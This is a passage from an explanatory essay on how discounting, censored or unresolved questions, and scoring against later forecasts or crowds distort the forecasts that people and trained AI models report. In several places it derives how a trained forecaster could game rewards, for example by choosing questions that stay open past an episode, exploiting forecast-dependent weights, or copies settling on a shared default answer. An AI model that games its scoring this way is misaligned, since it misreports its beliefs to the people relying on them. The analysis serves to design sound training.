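A developer could raise later payments to offset the discount. With a factor of 0.9, dividing a payment in year *t* by 0.9 to the power *t* makes all outcomes count equally again. But the developer has to know the forecaster's discount factor. If the true factor is 0.9 but the developer assumes 0.95, the best report in the ten-year example is still about 36%. If the developer assumes 0.8, it falls to 21%, which is even further from the honest 30%. Different people discount at different rates, so one payment scheme can't be right for all of them.

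Compensating forecasters for waiting doesn't necessarily give them much reason to make an effort either. *Mantic Monday*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a proposal to invest the stakes in a prediction market in an index fund until the question resolves. At 5% a year, the money would grow 131-fold over a century. Correcting a 5% error in a market price would raise that to 138-fold, but finding investments that returned 6% a year would raise it to 339-fold, so a skilled forecaster would do better to look for those investments.

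For most purposes, Hoga and Lehmann prefer to turn open-date questions into fixed-date ones. The developer replaces one question that pays when the event occurs with ten that ask whether it will have happened by the end of year one, year two, and so on. Each pays on its own date whatever the answer. The honest reports are 3%, 6% and so on up to 30%, and discounting only reduces the weight of each later question as a whole. The ten answers also show when the forecaster expects the event, though only to the nearest year.

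This works only if the developer controls when the reward arrives. If the event happens in year two, the developer has to withhold the reward for the ten-year question for another eight years. The public, by contrast, would credit a pundit who predicted the event as soon as it happened. And a deadline late enough to cover slow processes such as climate change may be too distant for the forecaster to care about.

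Paying forecasters nothing would remove their financial reason to exaggerate, but also their financial reason to be accurate. It may not remove the bias. Most Metaculus forecasts earn no money, so if impatience explains the gap there, concern for reputation was enough to cause it.

Finally, someone who knows the weights could correct the reports afterwards, as described in the previous section. But the weight of 1.68 in the ten-year example depends on when the forecaster expects the event as well as on the discount factor. With the same factor of 0.9, a report of 42% is also optimal for someone who thinks the event has a 22% chance of happening in year one and none after that, or a 42% chance in year ten and none before. Asking for a forecast of the whole distribution over time solves this part of the problem, because dividing the probability reported for each year by that year's discount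 and scaling the results to add up to 100% recovers the forecaster's beliefs. This still requires knowing the discount factor, which can't be inferred from the Metaculus data.

### Where discounting could enter AI training

Early rewards don't count for more in training unless something in the program's design makes them. In replay, the program can calculate every score immediately, so an event that took three months to happen counts as much as one that took three days. The examples below are derivations for other designs, and they assume that the model learns the report with the highest weighted score. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained forecasters show these biases.

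Reinforcement learning often discounts rewards by a fixed factor at each step of an episode. This is harmless if the episode is a single forecast. Suppose instead that an AI agent manages a set of forecasts over a year, takes one step per day, and receives each score on the day the question resolves. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward received after 365 steps is worth only 2.6% of its original value. If an event has a 30% chance of happening during the year, spread evenly, the agent's best report at the start is 82%. With a factor of 0.999, it is 34%.

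The remedies are easier to apply here than with people because the developer chooses the discount factor and doesn't have to guess how much to raise later rewards. Even more simply, the developer could set the factor to 1 for forecasting scores, or credit each score in full to the step at which the agent made the report.

A training pipeline can also favour early outcomes without any explicit discount. Suppose a developer asks many questions like the ten-year example on the same day, then runs one round of training at the end of each year on all the questions resolved so far. By the end of year ten, a question that resolved yes in year one has appeared in ten rounds, while one that resolved no has appeared only in the last. On average, a yes gets 5.5 times as much weight as a no, and the tilted report is 70%. Another ten years of training on the same questions would shrink the extra weight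 and lower the tilted report to 38%.

Even if the developer used every question exactly once, some questions could affect the model more than others. For the first nine years, the model would be trained only on questions that resolved yes. If the developer also shrank the updates by 10% each year, the early yes answers would get the same relative weights as under a discount factor of 0.9. But later updates can overwrite earlier ones, so the final report could be higher or lower than 42%.

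The questions that resolve first may be an uneven sample. For example, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 41 questions that asked for the date of some development. Only seven had resolved, six of them early. The next section covers questions that are still open when training stops and so never contribute a score.

A developer can prevent the uneven weighting by holding every question until its scheduled deadline, even if it resolves earlier, and then using it equally often whether the answer is yes or no. Questions with short deadlines may still enter training sooner and more often than questions with long ones, but their extra weight is the same for either answer.

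## Questions still open when the episode or the training run ends

A developer can wait until each question's deadline to score it only if training lasts that long. Suppose the developer asks the ten-year question at the start of training and stops after year three. There is a 9% chance that the event has happened by then and the question has resolved yes. Otherwise the question is still open, because it can't resolve no before the end of year ten. The developer has to decide how to score an open question, and that decision changes which report has the highest expected score.

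### What an open question earns

The simplest choice is to drop open questions. Then only a "yes" outcome produces a score, so the expected reward is 0.09 × *S*(*p*, 1) and the best report is 100%, as with any weighting that ignores "no" outcomes. Giving every open question a fixed reward doesn't change the best report, because it adds the same amount whatever the report is. In GRPO the two choices have the same effect, because all the sampled answers to an open question would get the same reward and none would differ from the group average.

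The developer could instead score questions that are still open as if they had resolved no. The expected reward becomes 0.09 × *S*(*p*, 1) + 0.91 × *S*(*p*, 0), and the best report is 9%, the forecaster's probability that the event will happen within three years. This does no harm if the developer relabels the question, but anyone who reads the 9% as a ten-year forecast will think the event less than a third as likely as the forecaster does.

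Many questions can close early with either answer. For example, two companies planning a merger might complete it or abandon it well before the deadline. If 60% of yes outcomes but only 20% of no outcomes settle before training stops, and the developer drops the unsettled questions, a yes is three times as likely to be scored as a no. A forecaster who believes the merger has a 30% chance should then multiply the odds by three, from 3:7 to 9:7, and gets the best expected score by reporting about 56%.

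| Treatment of open questions | Best report, ten-year example | Best report, merger |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them or give a fixed reward | 100% | 56% |
| Score them as no | 9% | 18% |
| Score them as yes | 100% | 86% |
| Wait for the deadline | 30% | 30% |

Losing many questions is not itself the problem, as long as the same share of each answer settles in time.

### Choosing questions by deadline

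A developer can avoid the bias by using a question only once its deadline has passed, even if the answer came earlier. The deadline is fixed when the question is asked, so this rule can't favour either answer.

Suppose that at the start of each of the past 12 years, a developer asked a large batch of questions like the ten-year example. Only the three oldest batches have reached their deadlines. If the developer trains on every resolved question, those three batches supply yes and no answers in the right proportion, but the nine recent ones supply only yes answers, so 52% of the answers are yes. Training on only the three oldest batches brings the figure back to 30%.

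A model that can tell the batches apart would score even better under the faulty rule by reporting 30% for the old batches and 100% for the recent ones. Forecasting questions usually state their deadlines, so a model could learn to tell them apart. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, showed the effect with 10,000 simulated cases in which observation stopped at different times. They trained two neural networks to predict whether an event would have happened by each date, dropping cases whose observation had already stopped without an event. The network without information about the stopping times overestimated the risk throughout. The one that could infer them gave estimates fairly close to the true probability up to the stopping time, then predicted that the event was almost certain.

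Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, named the problem and measured it on Metaculus. He collected 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions in August 2024, and the deadlines for 35 of them had not yet passed. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. All 35 events had happened, since otherwise the questions would still have been open. Including these questions raised the frequency of yes answers, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points, although they made up 1.7% of the data. Metaculus corrects for this bias in its public track record.

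In an evaluation, the bias only makes good forecasters look as if they underestimated the risk. Lehmann notes that forecasters or models that learn from such data may become worse, because they learn to raise forecasts that were already right.

Keeping only resolved questions can also give away answers when developers test a model on past events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the question had resolved by 2025 can infer that the answer is no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues, had resolved early in this way. They recommend using only questions for which the evaluator could by now have confirmed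 any possible answer, which is a version of the deadline rule.

Under this rule, a developer who has collected questions for three years can train on those with deadlines of up to three years, but not on any ten-year ones. The developer also has to keep a record of the original deadlines. If a database overwrites them with the dates on which questions resolved, selecting by the recorded date brings the bias back.

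### How published datasets choose their questions

Most developers of forecasting models avoid most of this problem by asking about the near future. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes training questions that a language model wrote from about 800 web sources, with resolution dates three to seven days after the forecast. The developers added questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, but only if they resolved after the model's forecasts had been collected or training had finished, so that the model couldn't find the answers online. Such a filter is harmless if it uses scheduled resolution dates, but using actual dates would remove questions about events that happened during training and push forecasts down.

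In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used events that were certain to resolve by a set time, days or weeks after the forecast. But they discarded examples that their resolving model couldn't settle with high confidence. Whether an example was kept may depend on its outcome, because a bankruptcy usually makes the news, while a month without one often leaves nothing for the resolver to find.

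The live system built by Han and colleagues has a similar weakness, since it discards the roughly 36% of questions whose answers it can't retrieve on schedule. Suppose 30% of events happen, and the system retrieves 75% of yes answers and 60% of no answers, which would leave about that share missing. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance would then get the best expected score by reporting 35%. The actual difference between the two retrieval rates could be larger, smaller or in the other direction, and developers could measure it by checking the missing questions a few weeks later.

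Some datasets include only questions that have already resolved. Levy took such questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a play-money prediction market. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a test set drawn from Polymarket questions that resolved between January 1 and May 8, 2026. The developers chose among them with a points system that favoured questions with several correct answers, so the selection depended directly on the outcomes. Selecting on outcomes matters less in a test set than in a training set, but it could still make a model with honest forecasts look miscalibrated.

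Questions written from news articles can be biased even if all their deadlines have passed. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a training set built by having a language model turn daily articles into questions and propose a resolution date for each. Paleka and colleagues point out that news covers events that happened but rarely mentions uninteresting ones that didn't. On one earlier set of yes-or-no questions written from news, they found that even weak classifiers could get more than 80% right by using shortcuts in the questions. The deadline rule can't remove this bias, because the outcomes had already influenced which questions were written.

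### Weighting the answers that arrive in time

Medical researchers have long had a version of this problem. If a study of cancer patients ends after five years, the researchers know that some patients survived at least that long, but not how much longer they lived. Statisticians call these patients' survival times right-censored.

A common remedy gives more weight to outcomes that the researchers were less likely to observe. Let *G*(*s*) be the chance that observation of a case lasts at least until time *s*. To score a report *p* that an event will happen by time *t*, the evaluator uses

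$$-\frac{(1-p)^2}{G(T)} \text{ if the event happened at } T \le t, \qquad -\frac{p^2}{G(t)} \text{ if it had not happened by } t,$$

and zero if observation stopped before either was known. An outcome with a one-in-four chance of being observed therefore counts four times when it does appear. On average each outcome gets its proper weight, and the expected score equals the ordinary Brier score. Statisticians call this inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting.

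In the 12 batches, an event in the first year of a question is visible in every batch and gets a weight of 1, while a no is visible in only three and gets a weight of 4. With these weights, the best report for a model that can't tell the batches apart is 30%. The developer can correct the merger example in the same way, by dividing each yes score by 0.6 and each no score by 0.2. But if the developer wrongly believes that 30% of no outcomes settle in time, the best report is 39%.

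The method can't help if one answer has no chance of being observed. If training on the ten-year question stops after year three, no weight can make up for the missing "no" answers. If the chance is very small, a few cases with huge weights can dominate the total. Kvamme and Borgan limited the weights to 100 in some of their tests, which makes the scores less noisy but introduces some bias.

They also found that the method can fail when a model's inputs reveal how long observation lasted. Using real data from KKBox, a music streaming service whose customers they followed until January 29, 2017, they compared a model trained by dropping customers whose observation had ended with one that treated those customers correctly. With the most common way of estimating the weights, the first model scored better at long horizons, even though it was biased. The ranking reversed when they scored each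 horizon using only customers who had joined early enough to be followed for that long. They call this the administrative Brier score, and it amounts to selection by deadline at each horizon. It seems the safer choice for forecasting questions because it needs no estimated weights and developers know the deadlines.

Weighting also assumes that, given what the forecaster already knows, the outcome is independent of when observation ends. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) discusses this assumption for forecasts of kidney injury in intensive care, where observation ends when a patient leaves or dies. If the severity of the illness affects both the risk of injury and when observation ends, and the records don't fully capture that severity, the true probabilities may no longer get the best expected score. A developer who stopped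 following a ceasefire once newspapers stopped covering it would have the same problem, because newspapers probably stop covering a ceasefire sooner if it holds.

The weights used to score censored data must not depend on the forecast being scored. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) extended four standard scores to censored data and proved them proper under certain conditions. Some of these scores need weights based on the true distribution of event times, which an evaluator doesn't know and may estimate from the forecast. In simulations by Jonkers and colleagues, these scores ranked the true forecast first with the correct weights. When the weights came from each forecast instead, some scores ranked the true forecast last of five, behind four designed to exploit the weighting. A model might learn to produce such forecasts during training without anyone designing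 them.

Scoring open cases as no causes a problem for advertisers. Someone may click on an advertisement today and buy the product next week, so recent clicks that will lead to sales look like failures. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui et al., 2020) presents a way to estimate how much weight each apparent yes and no should get. Yasui and colleagues took older data with known outcomes and checked which sales would have been missing if collection had stopped at an earlier date. In the ten-year example, a yes after three years would need a weight of 0.30/0.09, or 3.33, and an apparent no a weight of 0.70/0.91, or 0.77. But calculating these weights requires the 30% that the forecast is supposed to provide. Advertisers can estimate the weights from many similar clicks, while a developer asking about one-off political events usually has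 no comparable data.

### Scoring the years that have passed

The developer can learn something about a forecast before its question resolves. If the event hasn't happened after three years, a forecast that gave it a 60% chance of happening by then looks worse than one that gave it 9%. To use this evidence, the developer needs the forecaster's probability for each year as well as for the full ten years.

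Jonkers and colleagues give a general method for scoring a forecast after cutting it off at the same point as the data. In the ten-year example, this leaves four possible outcomes: an event in year one, year two or year three, or no event so far. The honest probabilities are 3%, 3%, 3% and 91%. Under the log score, a forecaster who reports them earns ln 0.03 if the event happens in year two and ln 0.91 if the question is still open. The forecaster's expected score is highest only when all four probabilities are reported honestly.

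But the score gives the developer no information about the remaining seven years. A forecaster who reports 3% for each of the first three years gets the same score whether the ten-year total is 9%, 30% or 100%. Jonkers and colleagues make the same point about medical studies, where estimating a five-year risk from two years of observation requires extrapolation.

Scores of this kind have also been used to train models. In the kidney study, a model trained on cut-off forecasts had a better Brier score for injuries within 24 hours (−0.071) than a similar model that ignored the censoring (−0.081). This suggests that the method can work as a training reward as well as a way to compare finished forecasts, at least where observation covers the whole period of interest.

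*When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) shows that widely used Brier and log scores for censored data are strictly proper if everyone eventually has the event, but can become improper if the study ends before then. In that case, the weighted Brier score favours forecasts that underestimate survival, especially late in the study. The log score performed well in the paper's simulations. Zobolas and colleagues suggest leaving out the last part of the study when averaging the Brier score over time, for example everything after the 80th percentile of observation times.

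The log score can also be split over time. If an honest forecast gives a 0.70 chance of no event in ten years and none occurs, it scores ln 0.70, or −0.3567. Of this, ln 0.91, or −0.0943, is certain after three years, where 0.91 is the forecast chance of no event in that period. The remaining −0.2624 is the log of 0.70/0.91, the chance of no event in the last seven years given none in the first three. The developer can award each year's part of the score when that year ends, and can stop at any time without giving the forecaster a reason to misreport the years already covered.

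Scoring in this way would also remove the tilt from discounting, as fixed-date questions do. Each score depends on whether the event happens in a particular year, given that it hasn't happened before, and the answer, yes or no, arrives at the end of that year. The developer could also use the Brier score for each yearly question, although the total would no longer equal the Brier score for the whole decade.

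Many forecasts give only a total probability for the whole forecast period. Lehmann's example is the US Geological Survey's 2008 set of 30-year earthquake forecasts for California. In 2019, earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the forecast chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 was less than 10%. Nobody can fairly judge the 30-year forecasts before 2038. If the agency had published a probability for each year, researchers could already have scored the years that had passed.

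Lehmann suggests that evaluators could fill in the missing yearly figures by assuming, for example, a constant yearly risk. This assumption may be reasonable for earthquakes, but it can create a new incentive to misreport. Suppose a developer takes 30% of any ten-year forecast as the forecast for the first three years and scores only that. Someone who believes there is a 20% chance of an event in the first three years and a 10% chance in the next seven would do best to report 67%, because 30% of 67% is 20%.

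### Finished and interrupted episodes

In reinforcement learning, an episode may end because nothing more can happen, as when a chess game finishes, or because it reaches a time limit. *Gymnasium* (2024), a paper on a widely used software interface for training environments, calls the first termination and the second truncation. No rewards remain after termination, but a truncated episode would have had more, so the training program adds an estimate of their value.

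The paper illustrates the difference with a racing game that stops after a set number of laps. If the program treats the stop as termination, the driver should optimize for exactly that many laps and needn't save anything for later. If it treats the stop as truncation, the driver learns to drive as if the race will continue.

Pardo and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when an agent treats running out of time as a real ending. In one test, the agent had to reach one of two goals on a grid, and some squares were too far from a goal to reach it before time ran out. The agent didn't learn the route that would be best with unlimited time. To correct this, they added the estimated value of the agent's last position whenever the time limit ended an episode.

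The distinction doesn't matter when an episode is a single forecast, but it does when an agent manages many forecasts and collects scores as questions resolve. Suppose such an agent's episode stops after three years and the program treats this as termination. A ten-year question that is still open then effectively gets a fixed reward of zero. The best report is therefore 100% if the question can resolve early only as yes, and 0% if it can resolve early only as no. If a question resolves on a fixed date in year ten, its score never arrives within the episode, so the agent has no reason to prefer one report over another.

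An agent that chooses which questions to forecast might also learn to pick ones that stay open past the end of the episode, because an unresolved question scores zero, which is better than any imperfect forecast scores under the log or Brier rule.

Treating the stop as truncation can restore honesty. If the event hasn't happened after three years, the chance that it will happen in the remaining seven is 21/91, or 23.1%. The correct estimate of an open question's value is therefore

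$$V(p) = 0.231\,S(p,1) + 0.769\,S(p,0).$$

The agent's expected total is 0.09 × *S*(*p*, 1) + 0.91 × *V*(*p*). This equals 0.30 × *S*(*p*, 1) + 0.70 × *S*(*p*, 0), the ordinary expected score for a 30% belief.

This works only if the estimate depends on the report the agent made at the start. If the program's record of the agent's situation leaves out pending forecasts, the estimated value is the same for every report, and reporting 100% is again best. A simpler mistake is to use the next value stored in memory after a truncation as the value of the old episode. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, warns that this stored value belongs to a new episode.

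Estimating the 23.1% is a harder problem. If every episode stops after three years, the program never observes what happens later and can't learn this number from its own rewards. If it uses 10% instead, the best report at the start is 9% plus a tenth of the remaining 91%, or about 18%. The estimated value is in effect a forecast of the last seven years, and the agent's report can only be as good as that forecast. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using such forecasts explicitly, with a model's later prediction replacing an outcome that isn't yet known.

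## Scoring a forecast against later forecasts

A developer who can't wait ten years for the outcome can ask for a new forecast after one year, when the forecaster, or someone else, knows more. The developer can then score the original forecast by how close it is to the new one. Every score arrives after one year, whether or not the event has happened, so discounting doesn't favour either answer. However, the method rewards honest reporting only if the new forecast is also honest.

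### Why a later forecast can replace the outcome

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance of happening and expects important news within a year. There is a 40% chance that the news will raise its belief to 60%, and a 60% chance that it will lower it to 10%. The average of these later beliefs is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10%, or 30%. The two figures have to match, because a forecaster who expected to believe 40% on average next year would already have reason to believe 40% today. If *I* is what the forecaster knows now, and *J* is what it will know later, including everything in *I*, then

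$$E\big[P(\text{event}\mid J)\,\big|\,I\big] = P(\text{event}\mid I).$$

Now let *r* be the later forecast. The developer can treat it as a partial outcome and pay

$$r\,S(p,1) + (1-r)\,S(p,0).$$

This payment is linear in *r*, so its expected value depends only on the average of *r*. If that average is 30%, the expected payment is 0.3 × *S*(*p*, 1) + 0.7 × *S*(*p*, 0), the same as if the developer had waited for the event. The best report is therefore still 30%. For the Brier score, the payment equals −(*p* − *r*)² minus a term that the report doesn't affect, so the developer can use the squared distance between the two forecasts as the penalty. Other ways of using the later forecast can fail to make 30% the best report.

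| Payment for today's report | Best report |
|---|---|
| Squared distance from the later forecast | 30% |
| Log score, weighted by the later forecast | 30% |
| Absolute distance from the later forecast | 10% |
| Brier score after rounding the later forecast to yes or no | 40% |

If a forecaster is scored by absolute distance from the later forecast, the best report is the median of the possible later forecasts, which is 10%. If the later forecast is first rounded to a yes or a no, 60% becomes a yes and 10% becomes a no, so the best report is 40%, the chance that good news will raise the later forecast to 60%.

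*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) proves that the squared distance is strictly proper if and only if the stand-in is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true probability on average. It need not equal the true probability in any single case, and here it never does, since it is always 60% or 10% rather than 30%.

If a later forecast is biased, scoring an earlier one against it biases the earlier one too. Suppose the developer scores the ten-year report against the same forecaster's report after five years. There is a 15% chance that the event will have happened by then, in which case the later report is 100%. Otherwise the honest later report is 17.6%, but a forecaster who discounts by 10% a year and is paid for that report at resolution would give 21%. The forecaster's best report today is then 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.21, or about 33%, compared with 30% if the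 later report were honest.

For honest reporting to score best, the later forecaster also has to know what today's forecaster knows. If today's forecaster has seen a confidential document that supports a belief of 30%, but expects a later forecaster without the document to say 20% on average, reporting 20% gives the best expected score.

### When one model makes both forecasts

Suppose a developer asks one model the same question twice, a year apart, and rewards it only for keeping the two reports close together. A model that always reports 50%, or any other constant, gets a perfect score of zero, while honest reports in the example average −0.06. If the developer uses the weighted Brier or log score instead, constant reports of 0% or 100% do best, because those scores reward matching forecasts more when they are certain than when they are uncertain.

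Suppose the developer scores today's report against next year's, and next year's against the actual outcome. Giving the same carelessly chosen number in both reports then worsens the expected score.

| Today's report, then next year's | Score for today's | Score for next year's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Always 30% | 0 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| 30%, then 60% or 10% (honest) | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.21 |
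| 30%, then 45% or 20% | −0.015 | −0.165 | −0.18 |

Honest reporting is still not the best strategy for a model that maximizes its total score. If the model updates only halfway in response to news, its earlier forecast scores better, and that gain exceeds what the later forecast loses in accuracy.

The developer can fix this by rewarding each report only with its own score. Next year's report is then rewarded only for its score against the outcome, so the honest 60% or 10% is best. Today's report is scored against that honest forecast as a stand-in for the outcome, so 30% is best. In GRPO, the developer could treat the two forecasts as separate tasks, each with its own group of sampled answers.

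The chain also has to end in both yes and no resolutions. In the ten-year example, a developer who stops after three years sees some questions resolve yes but none resolve no. Suppose the model gives the same report, *p*, every year while a question is open. In the first year, the average stand-in is 0.03 + 0.97*p*, which is higher than *p* unless *p* is already 100%. Training would therefore push the report up to 100%, just as if the developer had dropped the open questions. A model that changes its report with the date could avoid this drift, but nothing would correct its year-three report, and today's report would depend mostly on that one.

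### Temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers call this training method temporal-difference learning. According to *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (2026), it is the standard method for estimating future rewards. The program moves each prediction towards a target that contains a later prediction, and it applies the fix described above by holding the target constant during the update. The main alternative, Monte Carlo learning, moves every prediction towards the final result.

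A developer can also mix the two. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a version called TD(λ), in which the target is only the next forecast when λ is 0 and almost entirely the final outcome when λ is close to 1. Suppose a model makes ten yearly forecasts on a question that stays open for ten years. If λ is 0.9, the outcome makes up 39% of the target for the first forecast, and the later forecasts make up the rest.

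Later predictions are less noisy targets than outcomes. In the 30% example, the slope of the Brier score at the honest report has a standard deviation of 0.92 when the developer uses the outcome as the target and 0.49 with next year's honest forecast. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) makes the same argument about predicting whether a robot will complete a task. Both kinds of target have the same average if the later predictions are right. In the paper's tests, the model trained on later predictions tracked the robot's progress better. Its estimates stayed low at first, then rose sharply when the robot grasped and placed the object.

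But later forecasts are inaccurate early in training, and errors can build up along the chain. If each yearly forecast in the ten-year example is one percentage point above its target, the first forecast will be about 39% instead of 30%. Training can also become unstable, because updating today's forecast changes the same model's later forecasts, which are its targets. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites examples from the 1990s in which the estimates never converge. A common precaution is to take the targets from an older copy of the model and update that copy only occasionally. How much later forecasts speed up learning is also a long-standing question. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) gives bounds that depend on λ, but they cover simpler settings than training a language model.

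*The LLM Already Knows* (2025) comes closer to language-model forecasting. The paper trains a small predictor to read a language model's internal states as it writes an answer and estimate the reward the answer will get. After each word fragment, the predictor is trained to match its own estimate after the next fragment, and after the last one it is trained to match the actual reward. The paper uses these estimates to measure how difficult a question is for the model, and they span only the time the model takes to write the answer.

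No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to train a language model in this way to forecast world events. Levy used Polymarket prices as targets, which is related, but those were other people's forecasts from the same time, not the model's own later ones. Developers could test the method on questions that have already resolved by training one model on the outcomes and another on forecasts made with later news, then comparing both on new questions.

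### Scoring against a crowd

Other people's forecasts can also serve as the stand-in, which makes it harder for a forecaster to control both their own forecast and what it is scored against. Witkowski and colleagues tested a method that uses the average forecast of everyone who answered the question, moved further from 50%. For example, an average of 70% becomes 84%. They chose this adjustment because it had worked well in earlier forecasting tournaments, where plain averages tended to be too close to 50%.

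Scoring a forecast against the crowd's forecast gives a score immediately. *The forecasting proficiency test*, a post by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, says that reliably identifying skilled forecasters from outcomes takes about 100 questions. The project needed nine months to do it. Witkowski and colleagues studied 5,728 forecasts that 426 people in the project made on 98 questions. They found that scores against the crowd predicted people's accuracy on other questions almost as well as scores against outcomes did.

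Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested this score and four others, none of which needs outcomes, on 14 sets of human forecasts. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the people who scored best, usually the top 10%. These averages were consistently more accurate than four existing ways of combining everyone's forecasts, and the choice among the five scores made no significant difference.

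Both studies tested whether the scores can identify good forecasters, but not whether people stay honest when the scores determine their pay. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that a crowd average is always slightly biased, but they think forecasters are unlikely to know the bias well enough to exploit it. That defence is weaker for a trained model. If the forecast used in place of the outcome is usually too extreme, training will reward extreme reports whether or not the model can identify the bias. The score also penalizes forecasters who avoid a mistake that the rest of the crowd makes.

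### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with strong records, split them into two independent teams, and pay each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. Forecasters who expect the other team to work hard and get close to the truth should do the same. *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it.

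Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can settle on answers other than the truth. In one of Karger and colleagues' examples, three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once everyone expects one of these answers, nobody gains by giving another. Karger and colleagues show that the careful answer is the only stable one if the prize is worth the effort, everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number, and everyone knows that at least one participant always works hard.

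They tested the method on 1,284 online participants, who answered ten questions in early June 2021 about figures for June 30, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to three groups and told each group how prizes would be awarded: to the most accurate forecasts, to the forecasts closest to those of an expert panel, or by lottery. The panel was made up of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's average error, so lower numbers are better.

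| Group | Error of best guess | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The two scored groups did not differ significantly in the accuracy of their best guesses, and both were more accurate than the lottery group. On the second measure, the group scored on outcomes did significantly better than the group scored against the panel. That measure deserves little weight because it favours people who understate their uncertainty. It squares the distance between the outcome and each of five percentiles the forecaster states, from the 5th to the 95th, so a forecaster would get the best expected result by giving the same number for all five.

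A bigger limitation is that the superforecasters on the panel competed for prizes based on the real outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that people will make an effort to match experts who are trying to be right, but not what happens when two teams have only each other to match, as they would on a question about the next century. In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. Their forecasts converged, and Karger and colleagues argue that the resulting recommendations hold up in hindsight. But the method rewards convergence, so agreement between the teams is weak evidence that they were right.

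A forecaster does best to copy the other team's optimism even when they think it is excessive, and to ignore any information that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues reply that skilled forecasters have little shared bias and that large teams miss little information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. They also acknowledge that friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers in advance, and suggest keeping membership anonymous or using more than two teams.

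These safeguards would work less well if both teams were copies of one language model. The copies would probably make the same mistakes and could settle on the same default answer without communicating. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless propose the method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for long-range questions about threats to humanity, where nobody can wait for the outcome. They argue that it would be valuable even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead.

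### Markets that settle on their last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that never needs the real answer. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports, and add one of their own. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. If the last report is *r*, a forecaster who moved the market from *p*′ to *p* gets

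$$r\ln\frac{p}{p'} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p'}.$$

Someone who raises the forecast from 30% to 40% earns 0.11 if the last report is 60%, and loses 0.11 if it is 10%. The final few forecasters get a flat fee instead.

The fee is needed because the last forecaster sees the earlier reports and may believe them. Someone near the end could exaggerate, shift the last report in the same direction, and profit from the agreement. With enough forecasters in between, their evidence outweighs the exaggeration. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many are enough. If each person has a clue that is right 70% of the time, 45 later forecasters keep the expected distortion of the last report below one percentage point. If the clues are right 90% of the time, 11 are enough. These numbers are upper bounds, so fewer forecasters may be enough.

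The proof assumes that everyone is rational, starts from the same background probability, and has evidence that is independent of the others' given the true answer. If 45 people have all read the same misleading article, the errors in their reports don't cancel out. The same goes for 45 copies of a language model trained on the same data.

Even under these assumptions, honesty is one of several stable outcomes. Another is for everyone to give the same report regardless of the evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues discourage this by paying only for improvements, so everyone after the first person would earn nothing. This deters separate people but not a single policy that collects all the payments. If the market starts at 30% and every report is 100%, the first payment is ln(1/0.3), or 1.20, while honest reports can't earn more than 0.61 in total on average.

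Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments, and there is little existing evidence about the design. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a prediction market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the researchers paid traders according to the final prices. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had expected to be paid based on the real results, so their behaviour doesn't show how people would trade if they knew in advance that final prices would determine their pay.

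### Short-term proxies

Another approach is to find an earlier event that carries information about the later one. In *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, a talk at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, Tereick gives the example of whether AI will have superhuman abilities in 50 years. A possible proxy is whether an AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years. He suggests that subject experts write the proxy questions and skilled forecasters supply the probabilities, since knowing which developments matter is a different skill from judging how likely they are.

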